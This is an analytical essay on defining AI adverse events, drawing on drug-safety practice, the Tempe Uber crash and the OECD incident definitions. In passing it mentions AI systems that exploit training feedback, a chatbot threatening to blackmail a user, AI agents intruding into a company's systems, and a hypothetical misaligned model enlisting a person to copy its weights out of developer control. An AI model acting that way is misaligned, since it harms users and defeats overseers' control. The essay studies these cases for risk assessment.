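# What counts as an AI adverse event: separating misalignment from the harm it causes

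## Why harm and misalignment have to be defined separately

An AI adverse event is, roughly, an event in which an AI system acts against what people wanted of it and someone is seriously harmed. The term comes from medicine, where it means harm that occurs during or after treatment, whatever the cause. It has no settled definition in AI. Lawmakers, people who maintain incident databases and researchers who estimate catastrophic risk define it differently, so some may count an event that others leave out.

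A workable definition of an AI adverse event has three conditions: the system's conduct was misaligned, people suffered serious harm, and the conduct contributed to the harm. Either of the first two can occur without the other, and even when both occur, the conduct may not have contributed to the harm.

Misalignment is a system's tendency to act towards ends that its developers or users did not intend. Misaligned conduct is a particular action that goes against what they intended, whether or not it hurts anyone. A system can be misaligned for years without showing it. Severity is the size of the damage, in deaths, injuries, money, rights or other losses, while seriousness is a yes-or-no judgement that the damage crossed some threshold, such as the one at which a company has to report it. Causal attribution is the judgement of how far the AI system caused the harm. A hazard is an event or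 condition that could plausibly lead to harm, and a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not.

### A broad reading and a narrow one

Most of the difficulty comes from the word "intended". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reads it broadly, describing misalignment as a propensity for behaviour that conflicts with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. Its example is an early version of a leading chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, hack and expose them. Nobody intended such output, so on this reading the chatbot was misaligned, regardless of what, if anything, it was trying to do.

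The narrow reading adds a condition about objectives. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith limits misaligned behaviour to unintended behaviour that arises from problems with a system's objectives. If a system designed to make money on the stock market loses money because it misjudged whether a share would rise, the loss is unintended. Carlsmith does not call this misaligned behaviour, because the system was pursuing the right objective badly. He reserves the term for competent pursuit of the wrong objective, which he compares to a heat-seeking missile following the wrong target rather than a nuclear plant melting down.

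A system can learn the wrong goal even when its designers have specified the right one. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes systems that learn a goal which produces good results in training but bad results in new situations. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives a simple example. Researchers rewarded a system for picking up a coin in a video game, then moved the coin. The system still played skillfully, but ignored it and headed for the place where the coin used to be.

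One good reason to prefer the narrow reading is that mistakes and wrong goals probably respond differently as AI becomes more capable. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), lists improved capabilities among the remedies for AI mistakes. Greater capability does not correct a wrong goal, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to exploit the feedback that developers use to train them. It would therefore be unwise to combine the two kinds of event when extrapolating from past events to future risk.

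The drawback is that somebody has to establish what the system's objective was. Carlsmith concedes that he has no rigorous way to separate problems with objectives from other problems, and he suggests that, if necessary, researchers could stop talking about alignment and study unintended or catastrophic behaviour instead. Experts also disagree about whether AI systems have goals at all. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which gathered judgements from 272 experts, one participant attributed harm to human values imprinted in the model and denied that AI has goals of its own. Another would treat any action outside human intention as the pursuit of a goal, even if the goal arose very differently from a human one. Two people with these views could read the same log and disagree about whether it shows misalignment on the narrow reading, even if they agreed entirely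 on the broad one.

Including harm in the definition of misalignment creates a different problem. In their text, Shah, Irpan and colleagues define misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent. Their summary diagram uses a looser definition, in which the system takes actions that it knows the developer did not intend. (They use "know" very broadly, so that it covers a bias instilled by training.) The difference matters little in a paper about preventing severe harm, but it matters a lot for a definition of adverse events. Under the definition in the text, misaligned conduct without harm is impossible, so the coin-seeking system was not misaligned, because it hurt nobody. An assessor who adopted that definition would have nowhere to record such cases as warnings.

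### Four combinations

Keeping the two judgements apart gives a grid with four cells. The entries below follow the narrow reading.

| | Serious harm | No serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned conduct | Hypothetical: a system that aims at its overseers' approval gives a hospital a persuasive answer it has the information to recognise as wrong, and a patient dies | A game-playing system ignores the coin and runs to the coin's old position |
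| No misaligned conduct | An Uber test car kills a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona | An uneventful trip by an Uber test car on the same route |

The first entry is hypothetical because the real candidates are disputed. They include deaths linked to chatbots and the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The threatening chatbot belongs in the top right cell on the broad reading, assuming nobody was seriously harmed, but on the narrow reading its place depends on whether the threats served any objective.

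The bottom right cell can contain hazards. By the time of the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had travelled the route about 50,000 times with software that could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. Operators occasionally encountered pedestrians crossing this way. The gap in the software was a hazard on every trip, and any encounter in which the car would have hit a pedestrian if the operator had not braked would have been a near miss.

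### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49 (KPBS, 2019), as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

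Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle. Over the next four seconds it switched repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and never classified her as a pedestrian. With each change it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it predicted that she was standing still or would travel along the neighbouring lane, when she was walking across the car's path. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency.

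The system then suppressed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do. The company feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, and it relied on the human operator to take over. After that second, the car could no longer avoid the collision, and the design did not allow maximum braking just to soften the impact. The car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, and it hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

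On the narrow reading, this was a terrible failure but not misaligned conduct. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the car was pursuing some other goal. Its software was supposed to avoid obstacles and did so badly, like the stock trader that misjudges a share. Shah, Irpan and colleagues would presumably call this a mistake. Their example of a mistake is an agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance.

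The broad reading moves the crash to the top left cell, since Uber did not want its car to run anyone over. That classification is debatable, because Uber did intend the one-second delay, and it expected a system under development to fail sometimes, which is why it put an operator in the seat. Carlsmith faces a similar difficulty with designers who think a system will probably misbehave and deploy it anyway. He counts the behaviour as unintended but admits that the choice is not particularly principled. Whether the Tempe crash counts as unintended depends on how specifically one states the intention. The car's braking system behaved as designed, but the car did not complete the safe trip it was designed to make. I would treat the safe trip as the relevant intention, but a definition has to make that explicit.

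### Why the causal link is a separate test

Despite the software's errors, the NTSB judged that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start a response that prevented the crash. The agency also listed contributing factors, which were Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

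Yet a change in the software might also have saved her. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators its later software would have begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision-avoidance systems during testing to avoid possible radar interference, and Volvo's simulations suggested that those systems might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Both companies were making claims about what would have happened otherwise, and both had an interest in the answer. Their claims are compatible with the finding about the operator, because a death can have more than one necessary cause.

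A definition that requires the AI system to be the main cause would therefore probably exclude Tempe, even on the broad reading, while one that requires only a contribution would include it. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study of incident reports for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, requires a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. Its categories allow for shared causes, since it includes accidents involving driver-assistance technology among its examples of both AI failure and failed human oversight.

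A link of this kind is needed even in the top left cell. If the user whom the chatbot threatened had died in an unrelated road accident a week later, there would have been both misaligned conduct, at least on the broad reading, and serious harm. But it would be absurd to record the death as an AI adverse event. Real cases are rarely that easy, particularly when the harm results partly from a person's own decisions.

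A risk assessor has to choose between the broad and narrow readings before counting adverse events. If the crash was the only serious harm in the roughly 50,000 trips on the Tempe route, there was one adverse event on the broad reading and none on the narrow reading. The choice also affects counts in much larger collections. Hoffmann found that AI failure, which covers errors, malfunctions and bias, was the most prominent mechanism in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. Her examples include at least eleven incidents in which police made wrongful arrests because of faulty facial recognition, and an Arkansas program whose algorithm miscalculated home care for more than 19% of beneficiaries. The broad reading includes nearly all such cases, while the narrow reading excludes them unless someone shows that a wrong objective contributed.

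If the assessor chooses an interpretation after looking at the cases, the total will partly reflect what they hoped to find. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) adds two unresolved choices that could distort a count in the same way: how to separate near misses from realised incidents, and whether to count repeated occurrences of one failure as one incident or many.

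### Misuse by people

In misuse, the harmful aim comes from a person. Shah, Irpan and colleagues define misuse as a user intentionally instructing a system to cause harm against the developer's intent. For example, Microsoft and OpenAI reported that state-sponsored hackers had used ChatGPT for phishing, a case Hoffmann includes in her study. The chatbot did what its users asked, against its developer's wishes. A careless version of the broad reading, which considers only those wishes, would therefore count every successful phishing request as misaligned conduct. A better test is whether a person supplied the harmful aim. If so, the event is misuse, and the system's compliance shows that its safeguards failed.

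The test does not classify every case. An app built to make sexual images of people without their consent serves the aims of its developer and users, so the harm is neither misuse against the developer's wishes nor misaligned conduct, unless one measures the app against the wishes of society. Shah, Irpan and colleagues also describe a mixed case, in which a misaligned system recruits a malicious person to help it copy its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of the developer's control. Outsiders often lack the facts to apply the test because, as Hoffmann notes, they generally cannot tell which underlying model was involved, and therefore whether someone misused an existing model or built one for the purpose.

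Separating misuse from misalignment is worthwhile mainly because they need different remedies. Restricting who can use a dangerous capability helps against criminals but does little about a system with a wrong goal of its own. But a person who loses her savings to a fraudulent email is harmed just as much whether a criminal requested it or an AI agent sent it unprompted. An assessor who wants to know how much AI harms people therefore has to measure both losses on the same scale, even if only the second counts as an adverse event.

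## Medicine: the adverse event, its seriousness and its cause

Drug regulators have to record harms before anyone knows what caused them. A patient who collapses a week after starting a medicine may have collapsed because of the medicine or because of the disease it treats. Regulators therefore use one term for what happened and another for what the drug may have done. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guideline *Clinical Safety Data Management* (ICH E2A, 1995) defines both terms. An international working group completed it in 1994 for the regulators of the European Union, Japan and the United States.

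Under the guideline, an adverse event is any unfavourable medical occurrence in a patient who has received a medicine, such as a symptom, a disease or an abnormal laboratory result. The medicine need not have caused it. An adverse drug reaction is a harmful and unintended response to a medicine, and the term applies once a causal link is at least a reasonable possibility. A man on a blood-pressure drug who breaks his leg in a car crash has had an adverse event. If he fainted at the wheel, and the drug could have made him faint, he may also have had an adverse reaction.

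The three conditions for an AI adverse event make the term much narrower than the medical one. Someone who misses this difference will expect a register of AI adverse events to contain raw observations, when every entry would depend on several contested judgements.

### Serious and severe

In drug safety, "severe" describes intensity and "serious" describes the outcome. Suppose a patient in a drug trial has a headache so bad that she spends the afternoon in a dark room. The headache is severe but not serious, because she is never in danger, does not go to hospital and recovers completely. A mild heart attack would be serious, because it would put her in hospital.

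An event is serious under ICH E2A if it results in death, threatens life, requires or prolongs a hospital stay, causes lasting or significant disability, or is a birth defect. Assessors can also use their judgement to include other important medical events, such as drug dependency or convulsions that do not lead to hospital admission. An event counts as life-threatening only if the patient was at risk of death at the time, not if it might have killed her had it been more severe.

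Seriousness determines what a company has to report quickly. During a clinical trial, it has seven days to notify regulators of an unexpected reaction that is fatal or life-threatening, and 15 days for other unexpected serious reactions. A reaction is unexpected if its nature or severity does not match the existing product information. An expected serious reaction does not ordinarily need a rapid report each time it occurs, but a clinically important rise in its frequency may.

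This yes-or-no test works in medicine partly because each report concerns one patient. If a drug kills a thousand people, the number of reports shows the scale. One AI system could harm a thousand people in a single event, and a form that recorded only whether the event was serious would not distinguish it from one death. An AI register would therefore also need to record how severe each event was.

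### Grading the cause

Once a report arrives, someone has to judge whether the drug caused the event. The WHO-UMC system for making this judgement has six categories. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre developed it with national centres in the World Health Organization's drug-monitoring programme.

| Category | What the assessor has to find |
|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing, no other disease or drug that explains the event, a plausible response to stopping the drug, and a specific, recognised medical phenomenon. If necessary, the event also returned when the patient took the drug again |
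| Probable | Reasonable timing, other explanations unlikely, and a clinically reasonable response to stopping |
| Possible | Reasonable timing, but another disease or drug could also explain the event. Information about stopping may be missing |
| Unlikely | Improbable timing, with plausible explanations elsewhere |
| Conditional | The assessor needs more data or is still examining it |
| Unassessable | The information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can supplement it |

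If the headache began two hours after the first tablet but the patient also had flu, the link would be "possible". If she was otherwise well and the headache faded when she stopped the tablets, it would be "probable". Even if the headache came back when she restarted them, the link would probably not count as "certain", because headaches are common and have many possible causes. "Certain" suits events such as anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) immediately after a dose of a drug that the patient has had before.

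Doctors can rarely justify giving a suspect drug again, so the best test is usually unavailable, and most reports are graded "possible" or "probable". The Uppsala centre acknowledges that grading reduces disagreement between assessors but cannot prove that the drug caused the event or measure how much it contributed. A grade of "probable" expresses confidence only that there was some causal link. The categories are therefore little help with a case like the Tempe crash, where the argument is about how much the software contributed compared with the operator.

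According to WHO-UMC's *Clinical assessment*, assessors typically need several reports of the same event to establish a new danger, and they judge these reports together using the 1965 Bradford Hill criteria. The criteria include whether an association is consistent across settings and whether larger doses produce more of the effect.

### Injuries without errors, and errors without injuries

Researchers who study hospital safety use "adverse event" in a different sense, one that includes the cause. In *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients*, Brennan, Leape and colleagues (1991) defined it as an injury that was caused by medical management rather than by the underlying disease, and that prolonged the hospital stay or left the patient disabled at discharge. They then asked whether the injury was due to negligence, meaning care below the standard expected of physicians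 in the community.

This was the first report of the Harvard Medical Practice Study, which examined the records of 30,121 patients from 51 hospitals in New York State in 1984. Nurses and records analysts screened every file, and two physicians independently reviewed the 7,743 that met a warning criterion. The physicians used a six-point scale to rate their confidence that treatment had caused an injury, and a case counted as an adverse event if their ratings averaged at least four. Adverse events occurred in 3.7% of hospital stays, and 27.6% of those events were due to negligence. Most of the injured patients recovered within a month, but 13.6% of the events led to death. The researchers estimated that there were 98,609 adverse events across the state that year, and that 13,451 deaths resulted at least partly from them.

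An adverse event can happen without a mistake. A patient who reacts badly to a correctly prescribed drug she has never taken before has suffered one that nobody could have avoided. If her file recorded an allergy to the drug, the same reaction would be the result of negligence. In the study's second report, *The Nature of Adverse Events in Hospitalized Patients* (1991), Leape, Brennan and colleagues found management errors in 58% of adverse events, about twice the share that involved negligence. They inferred that many adverse events were potentially preventable, while preventing others would require better medical knowledge.

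All these figures leave out errors that injured nobody. Brennan and colleagues did not try to count them, because medical records are probably a poor source of information about negligence that does no damage. Their results therefore measure the consequences of negligence rather than its frequency. An AI register that starts from harm would also miss cases like the coin-seeking system.

The study also gives a warning about judgements of fault. When a second team reviewed the screened records from two hospitals, it agreed with the first on whether an adverse event had occurred in 89% of cases, and on negligence in 93%. The second figure looks better but is much worse. Negligence was rare, so two reviewers who usually answered "no" would agree most of the time by luck. The kappa statistic corrects for this:

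$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.61 for adverse events, which implies that chance would have produced about 72% agreement, and 0.24 for negligence, which implies about 91%.

Trained physicians agreed fairly well about whether treatment had injured someone, but poorly about whether the care was substandard. Deciding whether an AI system pursued a wrong objective seems at least as hard as deciding whether a doctor was negligent, so it is reasonable to expect similar disagreement until somebody measures it. Hindsight may also bias these judgments. The reviewers found negligence in 22% of the injuries that healed within a month and 51% of the deaths. Careless treatment may do more damage, but reviewers may also judge doctors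 more harshly when they know the patient died.

Later hospital studies have found quite different rates. de Vries, Ramrattan and colleagues (2008), in *The incidence and nature of in-hospital adverse events*, reviewed eight studies covering 74,485 records and reported a median rate of 9.2%, with 43.5% of the events preventable. Differences in record-keeping and reviewers' habits could explain part of the gap, so it does not necessarily mean that hospitals had become more dangerous.

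### Why regulators collect first, and what it costs

Careful judgements about cause take so long that a regulator that waited for them would leave a dangerous drug on sale for years. Harvard researchers later repeated the original method on 1,009 surgical patients at 11 Massachusetts hospitals. Advisory Board (2024), a healthcare research company, reported that the most recent admissions the researchers could use were from 2018, because of the time needed to recruit hospitals, collect records and have nurses review them. Doctors then spent four months verifying the events.

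Drug regulators therefore accept reports based on little evidence. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025) requires only an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspect medicine and an adverse event or other relevant observation. If a doctor or patient volunteers the report, regulators treat it as a suspected reaction even when the reporter does not mention a causal link. Some countries also require reports of medication errors caught before they reached a patient. These reports do not need an identifiable patient, so near misses can be recorded without being classed as injuries.

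This openness makes the data noisy, since many reports will describe coincidences. Other events go unreported, because most systems depend on somebody noticing an event and taking the trouble to send it in. The reports also lack a denominator. The Harvard researchers could calculate a rate because they had sampled hospital stays, most of which went well. A regulator with 500 reports about a drug cannot tell whether it is dangerous without knowing whether ten thousand or ten million people took it.

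### The California proposal

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California asked a group of academics for advice on governing advanced AI. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a government-run adverse event reporting system modelled partly on those for vaccines, aircraft and cyberattacks. The system's designers would have to decide which events to report, what information to include, who must or may report, and who receives the results.

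The main attraction is that regulators would not have to list every danger in advance. They could ask for reports of material harm to life, property or finances and learn about new threats as they appear. The system would also place a relatively small burden on developers, who would have to report only when something went wrong. Bommasani and colleagues present it as a complement to controlled trials and large studies, roughly the role case reports have in medicine.

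They propose to limit noise by starting with a tightly defined set of harms and widening it after periodic reviews. This is sensible for an agency with few staff, but it conflicts somewhat with the aim of catching surprises, and they acknowledge that the criteria must also be broad enough for unforeseen risks. They suggest countering under-reporting with mandatory reports from developers, voluntary reports from users, and incentives such as legal safe harbours. They are realistic about compliance, noting evidence that it is low even for mandatory reports of vaccine reactions. A separate chapter on transparency makes a useful suggestion for the missing denominator: companies hosting AI models could publish the number of downloads, queries or users.

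The reporting chapter contains no counterpart to the WHO-UMC categories. It does not specify how an agency would decide that an AI system had caused a reported harm, and it does not address whether the system was misaligned. This is defensible as a first step, since drug regulators also collect reports before judging them, but an agency would eventually have to judge the reports it collects.

### Reports on AI medical devices

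The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already receives adverse event reports about AI medical devices. Manufacturers of medical devices must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, found 943 such reports from 2010 to 2023 in a dataset of 823 AI devices.

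About 91% of the reports concerned malfunctions, so most described hazards or failures rather than injuries. The reports were also heavily concentrated in a few products. Two of these, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 reports. Babic and colleagues state that fewer than five devices produced over 98% of the reports, but in their own breakdown the four most-reported product codes account for only 82%. The two leading products may have been more dangerous than others, or their makers may have had more customers or reported more conscientiously. Without figures on use, there is no way to tell.

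The causal information was poor. Only two reports were filed as deaths, and according to the accompanying text, the device was not responsible for either. One injury report concerned a false-negative heart scan, which the manufacturer traced to a human analyst's mistake. Every report omitted the location of the event, and 73% omitted whether the reporter was a health professional.

Some AI failures cannot appear in a single report. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease that he turns out not to have. This is not evidence of a malfunction, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But if the device gives the same 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is wrong with it that no individual doctor would see.

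*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the reports also miss many devices with known problems. The researchers matched 903 AI devices to FDA reports and to safety notices from 18 European countries. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the devices, and 22 of those had no matching report or notice. Some recalls may have come before the device harmed anyone, and matching by name can miss records. Even so, an absence of reports is weak evidence that an AI product is safe.

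### Which causal clues carry over to AI models

Timing can only partly help establish whether an AI output caused harm. A developer's log can record the time of an output far more precisely than a patient can remember when they took a tablet. But pharmacologists know roughly how soon a drug should act, and nobody has a comparable estimate of how soon bad advice or faulty code would cause harm. A security flaw that a model writes into a program might do no damage for a year.

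Stopping an AI system while harm is under way helps show whether the system is causing it. If an AI agent is deleting a company's files and the deletions stop when an engineer shuts it down, the agent was almost certainly responsible. Shutting it down after the files are gone reveals little, because there is no recovery to observe.

Repeating the exposure is easier with AI than in medicine. An investigator could put the same agent, with the same instructions, into an isolated copy of the company's network and run it a hundred times without endangering anyone. Suppose the agent deleted the files in 30 runs, but in none after the investigator reworded one ambiguous instruction. Doctors almost never get such strong evidence of what caused an adverse event. However, the test requires the developer to have kept the exact version of the model, the conversation and the state of any tools it used.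 An update can remove the suspect version from service before an outsider has tested it.

A replay also tests only the system's behavior. When harm depends on a person's own decisions, as in deaths linked to chatbots, a replay may show that the model reliably gives a dangerous answer, but not what the person would have done without it. Checking for other explanations is therefore as difficult as in medicine, and often more so. Assessors can pool reports about a drug because the patients all received the same molecule, whereas two people who complain about the same chatbot may have used different versions and had entirely different conversations.

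The drug model fits worst when the injured person never used the product. Reports about children exposed to a parent's medicine offer a limited precedent, but drug safety forms are generally designed for patients who took the drug themselves. Elaine Herzberg was a pedestrian when Uber's self-driving car killed her. An AI agent can also damage the property of strangers who do not know it exists and would have no reason to report an AI adverse event when they discovered the loss.

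## The OECD definitions and the public incident databases

Public databases of AI incidents depend mainly on news stories, which may cover harm to third parties who never report it themselves. The databases take much of their vocabulary from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries that develops common policy standards.

### From hazard to disaster

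Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, proposed five terms for the OECD, drawing on a review of more than 30 existing frameworks, standards and laws. They define an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads "directly or indirectly" to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or harm to people's health, including their mental health
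- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment, which includes financial loss

The other terms depend on how bad the harm is and whether it has happened yet. The examples below are invented and concern an AI system that runs a city's power grid.

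| Term | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Could plausibly lead to an incident | An engineer finds a fault that could black out a few streets for an hour |
| Serious hazard | Could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster | The fault could also cut off an intensive care ward |
| Incident | Leads to one of the four harms | The system blacks out the streets |
| Serious incident | Leads to a death or to a serious form of one of the four harms. A disruption to infrastructure must also be irreversible | The blackout stops a ventilator in someone's home, and the patient dies |
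| Disaster | A serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources | The city loses power for two weeks in winter and needs outside help |

Near misses count as hazards. If an operator overrides the system a second before it would have cut the power, that is a hazard but not an incident. The five terms therefore don't form a single ranking by importance, because a fault that could have killed thousands but harmed no one is a serious hazard, while an hour without streetlights is an incident.

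Perset and Aranda leave each country to decide what "serious" means, though their wording follows the definition then proposed for the European Union's AI Act. Their definition of a disaster also sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial loss, so a blackout that counts as a disaster in a poor town could count as a serious incident in a rich one with spare generators.

The OECD definition covers harm that an AI system leads to "indirectly", so an event can still count as an incident when a human decision comes between the system and the harm. When faulty facial recognition leads to a wrongful arrest, for example, a police officer makes the arrest, and a definition limited to direct harm might exclude it. But the OECD definition sets no limit on how long the causal chain can be. If the arrested man loses his job and then his home, it is unclear whether the loss of his home is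 part of the incident. The definition also doesn't grade confidence in the causal link, as drug assessors do with terms such as "probable" and "possible".

*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), published by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sets a stricter test than the OECD's. It requires a clear chain of events from the system's behaviour to the harm, and the harm must be one that would not have occurred without that behaviour. It is not enough that the AI was part of a larger system that hurt someone. A self-driving car crash caused by a burst tyre would probably fail this test, but an assessor could argue that it was an OECD incident because it resulted indirectly from the use of AI.

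The OECD definitions don't mention misalignment. An incident can result from an AI system's development, use or malfunction, and Perset and Aranda state that "use" includes intentional misuse. A criminal who writes fraudulent emails with a chatbot can cause an incident, and so can a company that infringes copyright by training a model on other people's work, even if it never releases the model. The Tempe crash was a serious incident whether or not the car's behavior was misaligned.

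OECD serious incidents would therefore include almost every AI adverse event, along with many other events. A collection built on the OECD definitions can supply candidates, but someone then has to check them for misaligned conduct. Misaligned conduct that hurt nobody could appear in such a collection only as a hazard.

### What the databases admit

The AI Incident Database (AIID) defines incidents more loosely than the OECD does, as alleged harms or near harms to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. According to its editorial guide, editors do not independently judge every factual claim, so an entry may rest on an accusation that later proves false. If the operator of an Uber test car in Tempe had braked in time to avoid hitting a pedestrian, the AIID would class the event as an incident and the OECD would class it as a hazard.

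Even the AIID requires some kind of event. McGregor, Paeth and Lam explained in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) that submissions had piled up because they described risks that nobody had yet seen lead to harm. The database now has a separate category, "issues", for harms that have not yet occurred or been detected.

A third collection, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository (AIAAIC), also includes potential harm. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it defines an incident as a sudden event that becomes public and is a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. Read strictly, "sudden" would exclude an algorithm that underpaid disabled people a little each month for years, which the OECD definition could include. The AIAAIC definition also requires an event to become public, whereas editors of the other two collections rely on publicity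 only to find incidents.

How the databases collect incidents probably affects their contents at least as much as these definitions do. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) compares the AIID with the OECD's own collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The AIID relies on submissions, which human editors review, and 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of the 5,866 it had received. The OECD monitor takes groups of related articles from a news service and uses language models to sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated material. At the time of the comparison, the AIID held 1,460 incidents, while the OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

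Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) show in *Whose Risks Count?* how little the collections overlap. They combined all three databases, removed OECD entries that did not report actual harm, and merged records of the same incident. Of the resulting 9,001 incidents, 6,129 (68%) came from the OECD monitor and had no match in the AIID or AIAAIC. They may have missed some matches, because their method kept records separate when it was unclear whether they described the same incident.

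One of the unmatched records, from November 2021, concerns Meta's advertising systems. Advocacy groups had found that the systems still collected and processed the personal data of users under 18, although the company had publicly promised to limit the targeting of minors. The OECD monitor has an entry for this, but the entry's label in the combined dataset implies that Allmendinger and colleagues found no counterpart in the AIID or AIAAIC. Editors at those two databases might have considered it a continuing practice rather than an event, or perhaps nobody submitted the story.

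### Scoring severity

The OECD definitions separate serious harm from other harm but do not grade it further. In CSET's framework, Hoffmann and Frase left severity to a future version and concentrated on the type of harm. They distinguish tangible harm, such as a broken arm or lost income, from intangible harm, such as distress or discrimination, because observers can verify tangible harm more easily. One event can involve both. The Dutch tax authority, using a risk-prediction system, wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. The debts that followed were tangible harm, and the disproportionate targeting of immigrant families was intangible harm. Applying such a framework by hand is slow. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that 214 AIID incidents had CSET harm classifications.

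The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to score AIID incidents. It rates each one from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic") for ten types of harm based on CSET's categories:

- injury or death
- loss of money
- damage to belongings and buildings
- damage to infrastructure
- damage to the environment
- unequal treatment of different groups
- violations of human or civil rights
- invasion of privacy
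- harm to democratic norms
- toxic or malicious content

The scoring tool in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) works in two steps. The model first reads the news reports, summarises the incident and lists the harms. In a separate step, it scores those harms using only the structured list, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to errors. Mylius does not claim that scores are equivalent across categories. A 4 for financial loss is not necessarily as bad as a 4 for physical harm, so the sum of an incident's ten scores would be meaningless.

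His early spot-checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity score one or two points away from the one a person would have given, and a few were much further off. Errors like these would be a serious problem for anyone who used the scores to pick out AI adverse events. If they took every incident with a 4 or 5 for physical harm, for example, they could wrongly include or exclude many incidents near the cutoff.

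The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a more formal test, in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently scored ten incidents for all ten types of harm. Their agreement was only 0.31 on a weighted kappa statistic, which corrects for chance and counts a two-point disagreement four times as heavily as a one-point disagreement. Several language models agreed with the reviewers' consensus at least that closely.

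This result is less reassuring than it sounds, because agreement of 0.31 is a low standard to match and the comparison was not like for like. The human figure measures agreement between two reviewers before they discussed the cases, while the models' figures measure each model's agreement with the scores the reviewers settled on afterwards. Discussion tends to remove careless mistakes, so a consensus is probably easier to agree with than one person's first attempt. The researchers also ran each model three times on the same incidents. Across five kinds of classification, including severity, Claude Opus 4.6 repeated its own answers 94% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 69%. A model that often changes its answer cannot be reliable, although consistent answers can also be wrong.

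The test was a pilot with ten incidents and two reviewers, and the researchers plan a larger one. The tracker now covers 1,600 incidents, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* warns readers to treat its trends as indicative.

None of the ten scores concerns misalignment. The tracker also sorts incidents using MIT's list of 24 risk types, one of which is an AI system pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values. Allmendinger and colleagues used the same list, and their instructions describe this type as a system acting against its operators' or users' intent in pursuit of an objective. That is close to the narrow reading of misalignment. However, their coders could choose only one risk type for each incident. If an agent pursuing a wrong objective leaked medical records, the coder could file the event under privacy, and a search for misalignment would miss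 it. The instructions also use an agent deleting files as an example of a lack of capability or robustness, although some deletions might result from a wrong objective.

### One failure with many victims

Suppose a fault makes a pharmacy's chatbot recommend the same dangerous dose to 200 customers. An engineer might count one event because there is one fault to repair, while a doctor would count 200, one for each patient. The OECD definition permits either count, since an incident can be a single event or a series of events. Perset and Aranda add that small incidents can accumulate into a serious one, but they do not explain when to start treating them as a single incident.

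The AIID's editors write one entry for each specific event or traceable episode. McGregor and colleagues also proposed a category called "variants", because one machine-learning system can produce many incidents. Entries therefore vary widely in size. Mengesha and colleagues found hundreds of instances of the harm they were studying in some AIID entries and one in others.

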